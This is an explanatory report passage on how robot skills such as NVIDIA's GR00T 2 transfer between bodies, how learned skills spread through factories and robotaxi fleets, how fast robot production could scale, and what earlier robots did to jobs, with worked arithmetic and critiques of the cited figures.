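The most ambitious attempt at transfer so far is GR00T 2, which NVIDIA announced on 9 November 2026 (The Robot Report's *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL* (2026)). It combines two of the approaches above, a world action model and small parts specific to each robot body. The same network can control arms with grippers, hands with fingers and humanoids.

Its main test used 50 tasks that the robot had never practised. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) gives the average success rates:

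| Demonstrations of each task on the robot | Average success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 5 | 95% |

Even without a demonstration, the robot completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. Five demonstrations totaled less than three minutes of recordings per task, and the fine-tuning took about 30 minutes on one gaming graphics card.

The three minutes came on top of extensive pretraining. NVIDIA used 402,730 hours of video from cameras worn on people's heads, 10,184 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. Watching the head-camera video for 16 hours a day would take a person about 69 years.

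The choice of tasks makes the results look better than they would for an arbitrary new task. Infobae, citing TechRepublic, reports that NVIDIA picked the 50 tasks from those on which the model had already exceeded 80% success after five demonstrations. An average of 95% is much less surprising when every task had to pass 80%. If NVIDIA had tried 70 tasks, for example, and the 20 it left out had averaged 40%, the average over all 70 would have been 79%. The selection probably raised the other two figures too, since tasks that are easy after five demonstrations also tend to be easier after none.

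The three success rates show how much the robot's own demonstrations improve a pretrained model. They don't measure the gain from transfer, which is how much better the robot performs with pretraining than with the demonstrations alone. Measuring that gain would require comparing the 95% with the success rate of a model trained on the same five demonstrations without pretraining.

The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026) on a separate NVIDIA experiment with 72 tasks. Performance on a real two-handed robot rose from 50% to 70% as NVIDIA increased the human video in training from none to the full 69 years. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), published by the Chinese outlet Huxiu, describes these figures as progress scores, which would give credit for partly finished tasks. Either way, the 20-point gain is a real improvement, but a modest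 one for that much video.

NVIDIA also tested transfer between bodies more directly. A two-handed robot that had learned the task only from human demonstrations could line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet it 65% of the time. An arm with a gripper assembled a toy truck 60% of the time after learning from people who had used a hand-held gripper. The robots still needed general movement data of their own so that the model could adapt to their hardware. The human demonstrations replaced the task-specific teleoperation that developers otherwise have to repeat for every new job.

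For longer jobs, NVIDIA added a reasoning model that divides the work into steps and checks progress. With it, a robot assembled a toy plane, a tractor and a car in 98, 97 and 97 of 100 attempts, while GR00T 2 alone succeeded in 71 to 84. The reasoning model is slow, and a robot sorting rubbish waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions. Performance varied a good deal between tasks. A humanoid with a smaller version of GR00T 2 served popcorn in all 48 trials, but wiped up a spill with a towel under its foot less than half the time.

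NVIDIA promised to release the weights in December 2026, along with its method for transferring skills between robots. At the start of the month, neither appeared to be out. NVIDIA's explainer still lists the model as due by the end of the year, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* notes that nobody can judge the company's claims about its new models until they are released.

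NVIDIA says that GR00T 2 ranks first on two public benchmarks, MolmoSpaces and RoboArena. On RoboArena, testers at several universities compare pairs of policies on their own robots without knowing which is which, so a first place there is hard to dismiss as NVIDIA grading itself. But the benchmark uses one standard arm with a gripper, so the ranking supports the claim that GR00T 2 is a strong policy in general but is little evidence for transfer to robot hands or for the 40%, 71% and 95% figures, which nobody outside NVIDIA seems to have reproduced.

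### Forgetting

Learning a new skill can damage old ones. McCloskey and Cohen described this problem in 1989, after they taught a small neural network to add one to a number and then taught it to add two. The network quickly lost the ability to add one. Researchers now usually call this catastrophic forgetting.

A toy network with two weights, a and b, shows how learning a new task can make a network fail at an old one. Suppose the network can do the old task whenever a + b = 2, and it has learned a = 1 and b = 1. The new task needs a = 3 and doesn't use b. Training on the new task alone raises a to 3 and leaves b at 1, so the sum is now 4 and the network fails at the old task. The weights a = 3 and b = −1 would have worked for both tasks, but nothing in the new training data would lower b to −1.

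The usual remedy is to mix some of the old training data with the new, as Pan and colleagues did in *SOP*, so that changes that harm the old task also count as errors. A company that downloads a pretrained model often can't do this because it doesn't have the original data. NVIDIA's customers could mix in some of the human video that NVIDIA has released, though the recordings from their own type of robot may matter more.

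Developers can also leave the shared weights unchanged and train a small add-on for each new task. This preserves the old skills, but the new skill can't improve them, and the robot needs a way to choose the right add-on. Success on the new task, which is what GR00T 2's headline figures measure, doesn't show how well a robot still does everything else. To find out, developers have to retest the old tasks after each update, which takes longer with every skill the robot learns.

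### Touch

GR00T 2 doesn't use direct touch data. Infobae, citing The Decoder, reports that the researchers acknowledge this, and that the model sometimes misses small errors such as a half-tightened screw. That screw may look almost the same as a tight one on camera, but a person would feel the difference in resistance.

Adding touch sensors would create another transfer problem, since they differ between robots even more than joints do. One hand may have pressure pads on its fingertips, another may have a small camera behind a soft skin, and a third may only measure how hard its motors are working. Each kind of data would need its own method of conversion to a common format.

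## From a learned skill to a skill in wide use

A new robot can receive the phone-packing skill as a file in minutes. Diffusion, the spread of a capability from the first machine that has it to wide use in the economy, also requires physically suitable robots and workplaces that can use them, both of which take far longer to supply.

### Counting the robots that use a skill

A rough formula separates the steps:

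robots using the skill = robots in place × share with a suitable body × share updated × share at sites where the rules allow the skill and it pays

Each share is a fraction of the robots that passed the previous step. For example, the share updated is the fraction of robots with a suitable body that have received the new weights.

In a made-up example, there are a million robots. A fifth of them have arms and hands that can do the job, 90% of those have the new weights, and 30% of those are at sites where the rules allow the skill and the owner gains from it:

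1,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 54,000

| Change | Robots using the skill |
|---|---|
| None | 54,000 |
| Every suitable robot gets the update | 60,000 |
| Twice the share of suitable bodies | 108,000 |
| Twice the share of suitable sites | 108,000 |
| Twice as many robots of the same mix | 108,000 |

A share can't go above 1, so even perfect updating would raise the result by only 11%. Better bodies could multiply the result by up to five and better sites by up to 3.3, while the number of robots has no fixed limit.

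Faster updating also makes little difference to when a skill comes into wide use. If the share of suitable sites takes three years to climb from zero to 30%, cutting the update time from a month to a day saves about 29 days. Fast updates matter more once a skill is in use and the developer wants to fix a fault on 54,000 robots in one evening.

The formula counts robots and ignores how much work each one does, so a robot that runs one shift a day at half a person's speed counts as much as one that works 24 hours a day.

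### Five million arms

Most robots capable of heavy work are in factories. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). Factories installed just over 600,000 that year. At that pace, it would take more than eight years to install as many robots as are now in use, so a skill that needs a new kind of robot cannot spread widely until much of the stock has been replaced. The federation expects installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of about 7% a year.

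The robots are also very unevenly spread. China installed 354,000 in 2025, 59% of the total and about nine times as many as the United States.

Most of the five million robots probably have the wrong hardware for a learned skill like phone packing. A typical industrial robot is an arm fixed to the floor that repeats a programmed path with a welding gun or suction cup at its end. Owners could fit some of these arms with cameras, grippers and a computer that can run a neural network, but there is no good count of how many would be worth converting. Even 5% would be 250,000 robots.

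IFR (2026) counts almost 250,000 professional service robots sold for use outside factories in 2025, up 24%. Of these, 117,000 were for transport and logistics, and many of those were carts without arms.

### What people buy humanoids for

Humanoids could in principle help with both the body and the site, because a robot with arms, hands and legs might fit into workplaces built for people. There aren't many humanoids yet, and research firms disagree about how many there are.

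For 2025, the research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 humanoid robots (Fortune, 2026), Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*), and the research firm IDC counted about 18,000 (CGTN, 2026). For the first half of 2026, the lowest of three counts is from Smart Analytics Global (TechRepublic, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, 2026), the middle one is from Counterpoint Research (*Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026*, 2026), and the highest is from IDC (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026).

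| Research firm | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia | over 13,000 | |
| Smart Analytics Global | | about 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | 16,000 | over 22,000 |
| IDC | about 18,000 | nearly 25,000 |

Part of the difference probably comes from what each firm calls a humanoid, since some of these robots have two arms but roll on wheels. The firms agree that numbers are rising quickly. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to over 38,000. Adding the 2025 shipments gives about 54,000, equal to 1% of the stock of industrial robots.

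Few humanoid robots do factory work. In the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research, more than 60% went into entertainment, research and the production of training data. About 19% greeted or guided people, 13% went into manufacturing and 5% into warehouses and logistics. The last two groups amount to about 4,000 humanoids worldwide.

TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) seems to contradict this, because it puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments. Both could be right if "commercial" includes robots rented to dance at product launches, but in that case the 70% figure doesn't show that robots are doing manual work.

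Robot sales include machines bought to record training data, which may make later robots useful. Demand from theme parks and shops is more straightforward. IT之家 reports that AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks in China by the end of 2026, and that the robot company Galbot's pharmacy project with the delivery company Meituan has moved from a trial to daily operation. However, Counterpoint's Ethan Qi says manufacturing and warehouse use is still at the proof-of-concept stage, with clearer growth expected in the first half of 2027.

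This makes an older forecast by Counterpoint Research look optimistic. When it published its 2025 count, the firm predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72% of humanoid installations in 2027. Their share was about 18% in the first half of 2026, so it would have to quadruple.

### Figure's robots at BMW

News reports often use "deployment" for three different situations in which a robot works in a factory. In a demonstration, engineers show that the robot can do a task. In a pilot, the robot is tried on a real production line until a set date. In ordinary paid work, the customer keeps paying for the robot's work because it is worth the cost.

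The best-known example is the American company Figure AI's work at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. After a first trial in 2024, BMW Group stated that the plant had no Figure robots and no definite timetable for bringing any in. In 2025, the Figure 02 model worked there for 11 months, loading sheet-metal parts. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) reports that it contributed to the assembly of 30,000 cars. Humanoid Guide's *BMW deploys Figure 03 humanoid for Spartanburg logistics* reports that it loaded more than 90,000 parts and ran for more than 1,250 hours, in ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday.

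The total of 1,250 hours equals 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 working weeks, which is only about half of the 11 months. If the line had one robot, then either the full daily shifts began well into the project or the robot was idle for much of the shift time.

The robot apparently loaded three parts per car, and it took an average of 150 seconds of running time to do so:

1,250 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 30,000 cars = 150 seconds per car

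The target was 84 seconds. The average is well short of that, though waiting for the rest of the line may explain the difference, and all the totals are rounded. Humanoid Guide's other figures, more than 99% successful placement per shift and no human interventions, are also targets, so they don't show how well the robot did.

This was real production work, which most humanoids have not done. But "contributing to 30,000 cars" means placing a few pieces of metal for each car, and BMW Group calls the project a completed pilot. In Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*, Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, presents the 11 months as proof that humanoids are no longer laboratory experiments, while BMW's spokesperson says the lessons will support further development.

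In June 2026, the newer Figure 03 arrived for a trial of sequencing, which means putting parts in the order the cars on the line will need them. In *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* (Torka, 2026), BMW says that Figure "demonstrates" the robot, and Figure AI also calls this a first demonstration, although Humanoid Guide wrote in its headline that BMW "deploys" it.

In *Scaling Helix* (2025), Figure reported that in its own tests a humanoid took about four seconds to pick up a parcel and turn the barcode towards a scanner, and that it turned the barcode the right way about 95% of the time. At that rate, it would handle nearly 900 parcels an hour and leave about 45 facing the wrong way. The company supported this with an hour of continuous video, which is better evidence than a short edited clip but can't show whether the robot would keep working this well for a year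 or whether a customer would pay for it. Ambi Robotics' machines, which have no legs, had sorted more than 100 million parcels in paid work by 2025.

### When a robot pays for itself

CGTN reports IDC figures for 2025 of about 18,000 humanoids and $440 million in revenue, or roughly $24,000 per robot. That average covers very different machines. Noetix's Bumi costs less than $1,600, but robots of this kind are designed for interaction and movement rather than industrial or service tasks, according to Counterpoint, cited by Daily Maverick. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives about $13,500 for Unitree's child-sized G1 and a reported target of $20,000 for Tesla's full-size Optimus.

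IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the market value of industrial robot installations at $16.7 billion, or roughly $30,000 per robot.

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced one worker at $30 an hour and ran around the clock. The arithmetic is right, since 1,000 hours at $30 is $30,000 and six weeks contain 1,008 hours. But it assumes that the robot works as fast as a person, never needs help, and costs nothing to install or run. A more general version is

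payback in hours = (robot price + cost of fitting it in) / (wage × relative speed − hourly running cost)

where relative speed is the robot's speed divided by a person's. Fitting it in includes changing the workstation, connecting the robot to other machines, checking that it is safe and often recording new demonstrations. The Siemens team needed 2,535 recorded runs for a single packaging job.

Suppose that fitting the robot in costs $60,000, that it works at half a person's speed, and that supervision, repairs and electricity come to $5 an hour. (These numbers are invented.) The payback time rises to 9,000 hours:

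(30,000 + 60,000) / (30 × 0.5 − 5) = 9,000

That is about a year of non-stop work. At the 50 hours a week that Figure 02 worked at BMW, it would take nearly three and a half years, and a better robot may be on sale by then.

Halving the price of the robot in this example shortens the payback time by only a sixth, while bringing it up to a person's speed cuts the time from 9,000 hours to 3,600. Cheaper robots alone may therefore raise the share of suitable sites less than policies that are faster, more reliable or need less work at each new site. Better transfer would help diffusion most by improving policies in these ways.

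### One driver, city by city

Robotaxis are the closest thing to a natural experiment on how a learned skill comes into wide use. Waymo's cars share their driving software and already have suitable hardware, so updating them is a small part of expanding the service. The company still did not open everywhere at once, which suggests that copying the skill is not the main difficulty.

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in June 2024, in Los Angeles that November, in Austin in March 2025 and in Atlanta in June 2025. The gap between openings shrank from nearly four years to three or four months, presumably in part because the software had improved and the company could reuse most of what it had learned. But the preparations also overlapped. Waymo had named Los Angeles as its next city in October 2022, about two years before anyone there could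 simply order a ride.

Each new city takes several kinds of work:

- People drive the cars around to build a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights.
- Specialists sit behind the wheel while the software drives, looking for local problems such as unusual junctions or heavier rain.
- Employees ride in empty-fronted cars before the public does.
- The company gets whatever permits the state requires (California has separate ones for driving without a human and for carrying paying passengers).
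- Someone has to provide cars, chargers, parking, cleaning and repairs, and show the local police and fire services how to deal with a car that has no driver.

In Austin and Atlanta, passengers order Waymo's cars through Uber's app, and Waymo left much of the cleaning, repair and depot work to Uber. A partner can speed up that part of opening in a new city, but the work still has to be done locally.

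Six years after Waymo opened in Phoenix, its fleet drives about 200 million miles a year at its recent pace. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for about one mile in 16,000. Its safety results are good, so distrust of the software is probably not the only reason its share is so small.

The robotaxi rollout is an imperfect experiment. Snow or different road habits can require further training, so some of the delay comes from the skill itself as well as from depots and permits. Robotaxis also share public roads with people who never agreed to take part. A robot behind a factory fence should face fewer obstacles of that kind, though its work sites may differ from each other much more than streets do.

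### Why electric motors took forty years

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country started using a technology 45 years after its invention. This excludes the time the technology then took to spread within the country. Newer technologies arrived faster than older ones, so 45 years is a poor forecast for robots.

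Averages also don't explain the delay. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) examines one case in detail, the electrification of American factories. Edison's first central power stations opened in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power in 1899 and took about another two decades to reach half.

At first, factory owners mostly replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the long overhead shaft and the belts that carried power down to each machine. This saved some fuel. The larger gains came when each machine got its own small motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping them all. But this required a new factory, and owners whose old factories still ran well had little reason to build one. Engineers and architects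 also had to learn how to design these new factories.

Sending skills as software removes part of that last delay. Once one team has taught a robot to pack phones, other factories don't have to work out the movements themselves or find and train people to program them. Other delays remain, such as waiting for old machines to wear out, building power lines and getting a manager to agree to stop a profitable production line for a month.

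Humanoid developers also hope to avoid the rebuilding by making robots that fit into existing workplaces. That could shorten the delay considerably. But a humanoid at a workbench designed for a person may bring only limited gains, like the big electric motor turning the old shaft. Binder expects companies to redesign production around machines, for instance by mounting tools directly on robot arms instead of having robot hands hold them. If most of the gains come from such redesign, companies will still face much of the old delay.

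Chatbots are a poor guide to robots, and the formula suggests why. Binder points out that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. But billions of people already had a phone or computer, and nearly all of these machines could run a chatbot, whereas robot developers have to build the machines first.

### How many robots factories could build

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, looked for the component that would run out first if demand for robots soared. They concluded that it would be reducers, the precision gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, and their typical humanoid uses six, so

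3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

This assumes that nobody else gets any reducers and that the robots have fairly simple hands. Very dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. But suppliers are already expanding, and reducers don't need the extreme precision of computer chips.

Factories are the other limit. Building a new one takes six to nine months in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an existing car plant can take as little as six months.

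Denain and Rivière then imagine that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, and that everyone wants one. To them, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year seems clearly achievable by the end of 2030, up from 16,000 in 2025. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things go unusually well. Even at 10 million a year, building one robot for each of a billion manual workers would take a century.

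More modest forecasts assume no such leap. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts shipments of more than 510,000 humanoids in 2030, and TechNode cites a forecast of 500,000. Both figures are close to today's reducer limit, and they don't show what the robots will be able to do.

### Robots that build robots

All these estimates assume that people run the factories. If robots could do every job involved in making robots, including mining, transport and construction, each generation could help build a larger one. Researchers call the resulting growth an industrial explosion.

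Davidson and Hadshar of the research group Forethought set out three stages in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). AI first directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the system of robots and factories copies itself about once a year. In the last stage, tiny machines build things atom by atom and copy themselves in days or weeks. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doubling in *When will AI transform the physical world?*

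Going from 54,000 humanoids to a billion takes just over 14 doublings, so the time needed depends on the assumed doubling time. It would take about 14 years if the number doubled every year, 28 years if it doubled every two years, and 14 weeks if it doubled every week. The weekly figure is based largely on analogies with living things, which can copy themselves that fast. Nobody has built a machine that does the same.

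Binder also finds a doubling time of about a year, using a different method. US government tables from 2017 list what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each one owns. Binder replaced the human workers with robots and computer chips, and calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together. Output doubled roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Even a tenfold increase in the cost of the robots and chips made little difference, because they are a small part of the total.

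The main reason for the speed is reinvestment. Today an extra factory is little use without workers, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. An economy that can also manufacture its workers could put nearly everything it produces into further growth.

This would take time to reach full speed. In Binder's model of the transition, the economy's overall output takes several years to double, while robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

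Robots that only assemble other robots would do far less to increase production. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need between 40,000 and 120,000 workers. At 2,000 hours a year each, that is at most 24 hours of human work per robot. Assembly labour therefore does not limit production today, and replacing it would not ease the shortage of reducers. The argument holds only if robots can do nearly all the work in the supply chain.

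Binder argues that they could, assuming AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. On this argument, such an AI could also operate machinery, and the hardware is already good enough because people have long done skilled work with remote-controlled arms and simple hook-shaped prostheses. But when human operators steered the robots in the phone-packing experiment, they failed with a quarter of the boxes, which is a reason to doubt that the hardware is good enough. The trained policy did much better, so practice can make up for some of the difficulty, but the operators' intelligence alone didn't make the hardware easy to use. Packing a phone is also simpler than repairing a mine's machinery.

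### Materials, energy and demand

Binder argues that even much more expensive minerals would barely slow growth, because mining makes up only about 1% of output. But an input can be a small share of costs and still be slow to supply. Reducers are also a tiny part of the economy, and their current supply would limit humanoid production to half a million a year. The International Energy Agency found in 2021 that recent mines had taken more than 16 years on average from discovery to first production. A boom on this scale would presumably shorten that, since much of the time goes on exploration, finance and permits, but a model in which every industry can double within two years leaves out most of that time.

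Running the first few million robots would take little energy. Assuming a humanoid draws 500 watts on average, a million of them running all day would need half a gigawatt, about the output of one medium-sized power station. A billion would need 500 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity use of the United States, not counting the energy needed to make them. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in two. He expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold, and thinks switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one.

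The objection about demand is that companies build factories to sell things, and people can only use so much. Binder replies that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That shows people would like to have much more, but not that they will be able to pay for it, which depends partly on who owns the robots.

Growth also depends on how much of its output a society reinvests. With half reinvested, Binder's economy doubles every 20 months. If people keep consuming four-fifths of what they make and reinvest the rest, and growth falls in proportion, doubling would take about four years. That is still far faster than any large economy has ever grown.

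## Effects on workers

Binder's model replaces every human worker with a robot in a single step. In practice, people would lose particular jobs at particular times, and most of them would look for other work. Machines have taken over manual tasks for two centuries without causing permanent mass unemployment, so anyone who expects learned skills to be unusually disruptive has to explain what is different about them. The argument has three premises:

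1. Robots add tasks faster than people can retrain.
2. A skill that one robot has learned reaches many workplaces at nearly the same time.
3. Robots also learn the tasks that displaced workers would move to.

If all three are true, people will lose their jobs in large groups, need a long time to qualify for other work, and may then find that a robot does that work too.

### Adding tasks and replacing jobs

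Robots can already learn some tasks much faster than a person can change trades. NVIDIA's GR00T 2 needed five demonstrations and half an hour of fine-tuning for each test task, though NVIDIA had picked tasks that suited the model. A warehouse worker needs several years to become an electrician.

A job usually contains many tasks. The International Federation of Robotics' *The Impact of Robots* (2026) argues that robots can fully automate only some of the tasks in most factory jobs, which leaves people with the rest. The federation represents the robot industry, but its point is fair. Someone who packs phones may also clear jams, spot damaged stock and train newcomers.

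The tasks a robot can't do protect fewer jobs if an employer can regroup them. Suppose five packers each spend 80% of their time packing and 20% on other tasks, such as clearing jams. If robots take over the packing, the remaining work adds up to one full-time job (5 × 0.2 = 1), and the employer may keep one person and dismiss four. If the jams happen unpredictably on five lines in different buildings, the employer may have to keep more people.

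In *What will happen to all the jobs* (2026), the forecasting group RethinkX expects humanoids to take the dangerous and boring tasks first, which it thinks will give a false impression that robots only improve existing jobs. This prediction has no data behind it, but it's a good reason not to treat little disruption in the early years as proof that there will be little later.

### Reaching many workplaces at once

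The premise about timing is currently the weakest of the three. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) distinguishes robots, which only one user can have at a time, from algorithms, which any number of people can use at once. A learned robot skill needs both, so although its weights reach every site in minutes, each site also needs a robot, which is slow to install. According to *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), about two-thirds of the cost of a robot goes to local specialists who install, program and maintain it.

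When companies install robots slowly, the job losses from the robots' first skill are spread out over time. Losses from skills added later can come faster because the robots are already in place. If a warehouse chain already has 10,000 robots unloading lorries, an update that teaches them to fill shelves could change the work at every site within weeks. Sudden, simultaneous job losses are therefore more likely once robots are common than while companies are still buying their first ones.

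Lower prices could also raise demand enough to keep people in work. If robots reduce the labour needed for each unit by 30%, output must grow by 43% to keep employment the same (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43). If the price falls by 15%, customers would have to buy about 2.2% more for every 1% fall in price, which is a strong response.

Demand won't respond like that for all goods. Packing is a tiny part of the cost of a phone, so using robots to pack phones will hardly increase sales. For goods whose price depends heavily on labour, the effect could be large. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reports that Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito found that cheaper robots increased employment in the industries that adopted them, because those industries became more productive and expanded.

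### Learning the next job too

Someone who loses a packing job will probably look first at jobs with similar requirements. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) scores occupations by their exposure to robots, in standard deviations from the average. Exposure falls from 0.85 above average in the occupations that require the least education to 1.22 below in those that require the most. The gap is larger for creative ability, from 1.29 above average in the occupations that require the least to 1.07 below in those that require the most. A packer without further qualifications is therefore likely to find mostly other exposed jobs. However, exposure doesn't show that employers will buy the robots, and a worker can move to a less exposed job that pays no more.

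Displaced workers may also find jobs in occupations that don't exist yet. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites census research showing that most people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. This is strong evidence that economies create new kinds of work, but they have done so gradually. If new occupations account for 60% of jobs after 80 years, their share grew by an average of 0.75 percentage points per year. A general-purpose robot might also learn the new tasks, so people won't necessarily be the ones doing them.

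Economists have a further reply, comparative advantage, which holds even if robots are better at everything. Suppose a robot can handle 60 parcels or clean 4 hotel rooms in an hour, while a person can handle 30 parcels or clean 3 rooms. In the time it takes to clean one room, a robot could handle 15 parcels, but a person could handle only 10. As long as robots are scarce, it makes sense to have them handle parcels while people clean rooms.

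Comparative advantage is a convincing reason to think people will still have useful work, but it doesn't guarantee them a decent wage. A robot can clean three rooms in 45 minutes, so a hotel that can hire one for $40 an hour has no reason to pay a person more than $30 for the same work. If robots become plentiful and their price falls to $5 an hour, that limit falls to $3.75.

### What speed alone changes

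Speed can cause trouble even if robots eliminate no more jobs in total than they would have done slowly. The number of people out of work at any time is

people searching = jobs lost per year × average years to find a new job

The formula works as long as people find a job in less time than the wave of losses lasts. The table applies it to 500,000 lost jobs, with invented search times.

| Average search | Jobs lost over five years | Jobs lost in one year |
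|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 75,000 searching at once | 375,000 searching at once |
| 12 months | 100,000 searching at once | 500,000 searching at once |

If each job search takes nine months, the faster wave leaves five times as many people searching at its peak but ends sooner. The total time out of work is 375,000 person-years in both cases. A faster wave increases the total only if competition for jobs makes each search longer. If having 375,000 people apply for the same jobs at once lengthens each search from nine months to 12, the total rises by a third, to 500,000 person-years.

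Half a million is a small number for the United States, where employers laid off or discharged about 1.7 million people in a typical month of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At that rate, 500,000 is about nine days' worth. But most of those people had different skills and lived in different places. Job losses concentrated among warehouse workers in a few dozen towns would be much harder to absorb.

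### What earlier robots did to jobs

The best-known estimates concern industrial robots that mostly repeated programmed movements. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so the researchers estimated each zone's exposure from its mix of industries:

exposure = sum over industries of (share of local jobs × new robots per 1,000 workers in that industry)

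If 20% of a zone's workers make cars, and the car industry adds 50 robots per 1,000 workers, car-making contributes 10 robots per 1,000 workers to the zone's exposure. The study used the spread of robots in European industries to predict American adoption, in order to exclude causes specific to the United States, such as poor labour relations in one industry.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered local wages by 0.77% and the share of local people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot. Other regions gained from cheaper goods, so the estimated national losses were smaller, at 0.42% for wages and 0.2 points for the share of people with jobs. The national loss is about 3.3 jobs per robot if about 60% of people have jobs, since 1,000 workers then belong to a population of about 1,667.

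The local estimate is more solid than the national one. The exposed zones had not been declining faster before 1990, and the car industry alone didn't produce the result. The national estimate also depends on an economic model of trade between zones. If the national estimate still held today, the roughly 40,000 robots that the United States installs each year would eliminate at most about 130,000 jobs, and fewer if many of them replace old robots.

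*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to 402 German labour markets between 1994 and 2014. For each robot, manufacturing lost 1.7 jobs, but other sectors gained about two, mainly in services for businesses. The net gain of 0.3 jobs per robot was indistinguishable from zero.

The German offset is uncertain, because the 95% range around the net effect includes a loss of about two jobs per robot, or about four with the larger of the two reported error margins. Even those losses would be smaller than the six jobs lost per robot in American zones, so Germany probably did adjust more smoothly. The displacement was concentrated in areas with weak unions, which suggests that labour institutions mattered.

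In Germany, people entering the workforce lost more than those who already had factory jobs. Employers tended to keep existing staff and move them to other tasks, often with better pay, but hired fewer young people. More young people went to university instead of vocational training, so they may not have been worse off in the long run. Workers who had to leave their plant lost earnings and didn't easily recover them.

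Results for whole countries are milder than the American ones. In *Robots at work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) estimated that robots added about 0.37 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They found no significant fall in total employment, though low-skilled workers did a smaller share of the work.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer research follows individual companies and workers. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) finds that in the Netherlands between 2009 and 2020, firms that adopted robots increased output by about 15% and employment by 4% compared with similar firms, while employment at competing firms fell. Job growth at firms that adopt robots can therefore hide losses across the industry. For example, if a company grows from 100 workers to 104 while its rivals shrink from 300 to 290, the industry loses six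 jobs.

Wages in the Dutch study fell by 5.4% for workers whose tasks robots could do and rose by 3.4% for others. Part of that gap existed before the robots arrived, because firms that later bought robots already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs robots couldn't do. When Acemoglu and colleagues compared each worker only with themselves at other times, the loss shrank to 1% and the gain to 1.5%. The study counts any firm that imported more than about €2,500 worth of robots as an adopter, so some adopters may have automated very little.

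The evidence from British factories is more positive. Baksy, Chandler and Lambert (2025), in *Anatomy of Automation*, found that plants employed about 8% more people in the years after adopting their first robots than similar plants without them. Employment also rose at competitors and across whole industries, though the industry-wide result wasn't statistically significant in every version of the analysis. Drives & Controls' *Researchers find automation boosts employment at UK manufacturers* (2026) lists the team's explanations, which include lower prices, new tasks such as programming and maintenance, and learning by doing. Companies may also buy robots when they expect to grow. The two groups of plants had similar trends before adoption, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

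Elsewhere, the results vary with the place and the kind of work:

- Arias, César and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Automation and Jobs in an Emerging Economy*, found that robots raised employment and wages in Viet Nam between 2014 and 2020.
- Bělín (2026), in *Engines of Change*, found no economically meaningful effect on wages or job separations in Slovakia, whose economy depends heavily on car-making.
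- Mammadov (2026), in *Automation and Jobs*, found that more robots went with fewer jobs in routine work across 32 European countries between 1994 and 2019.

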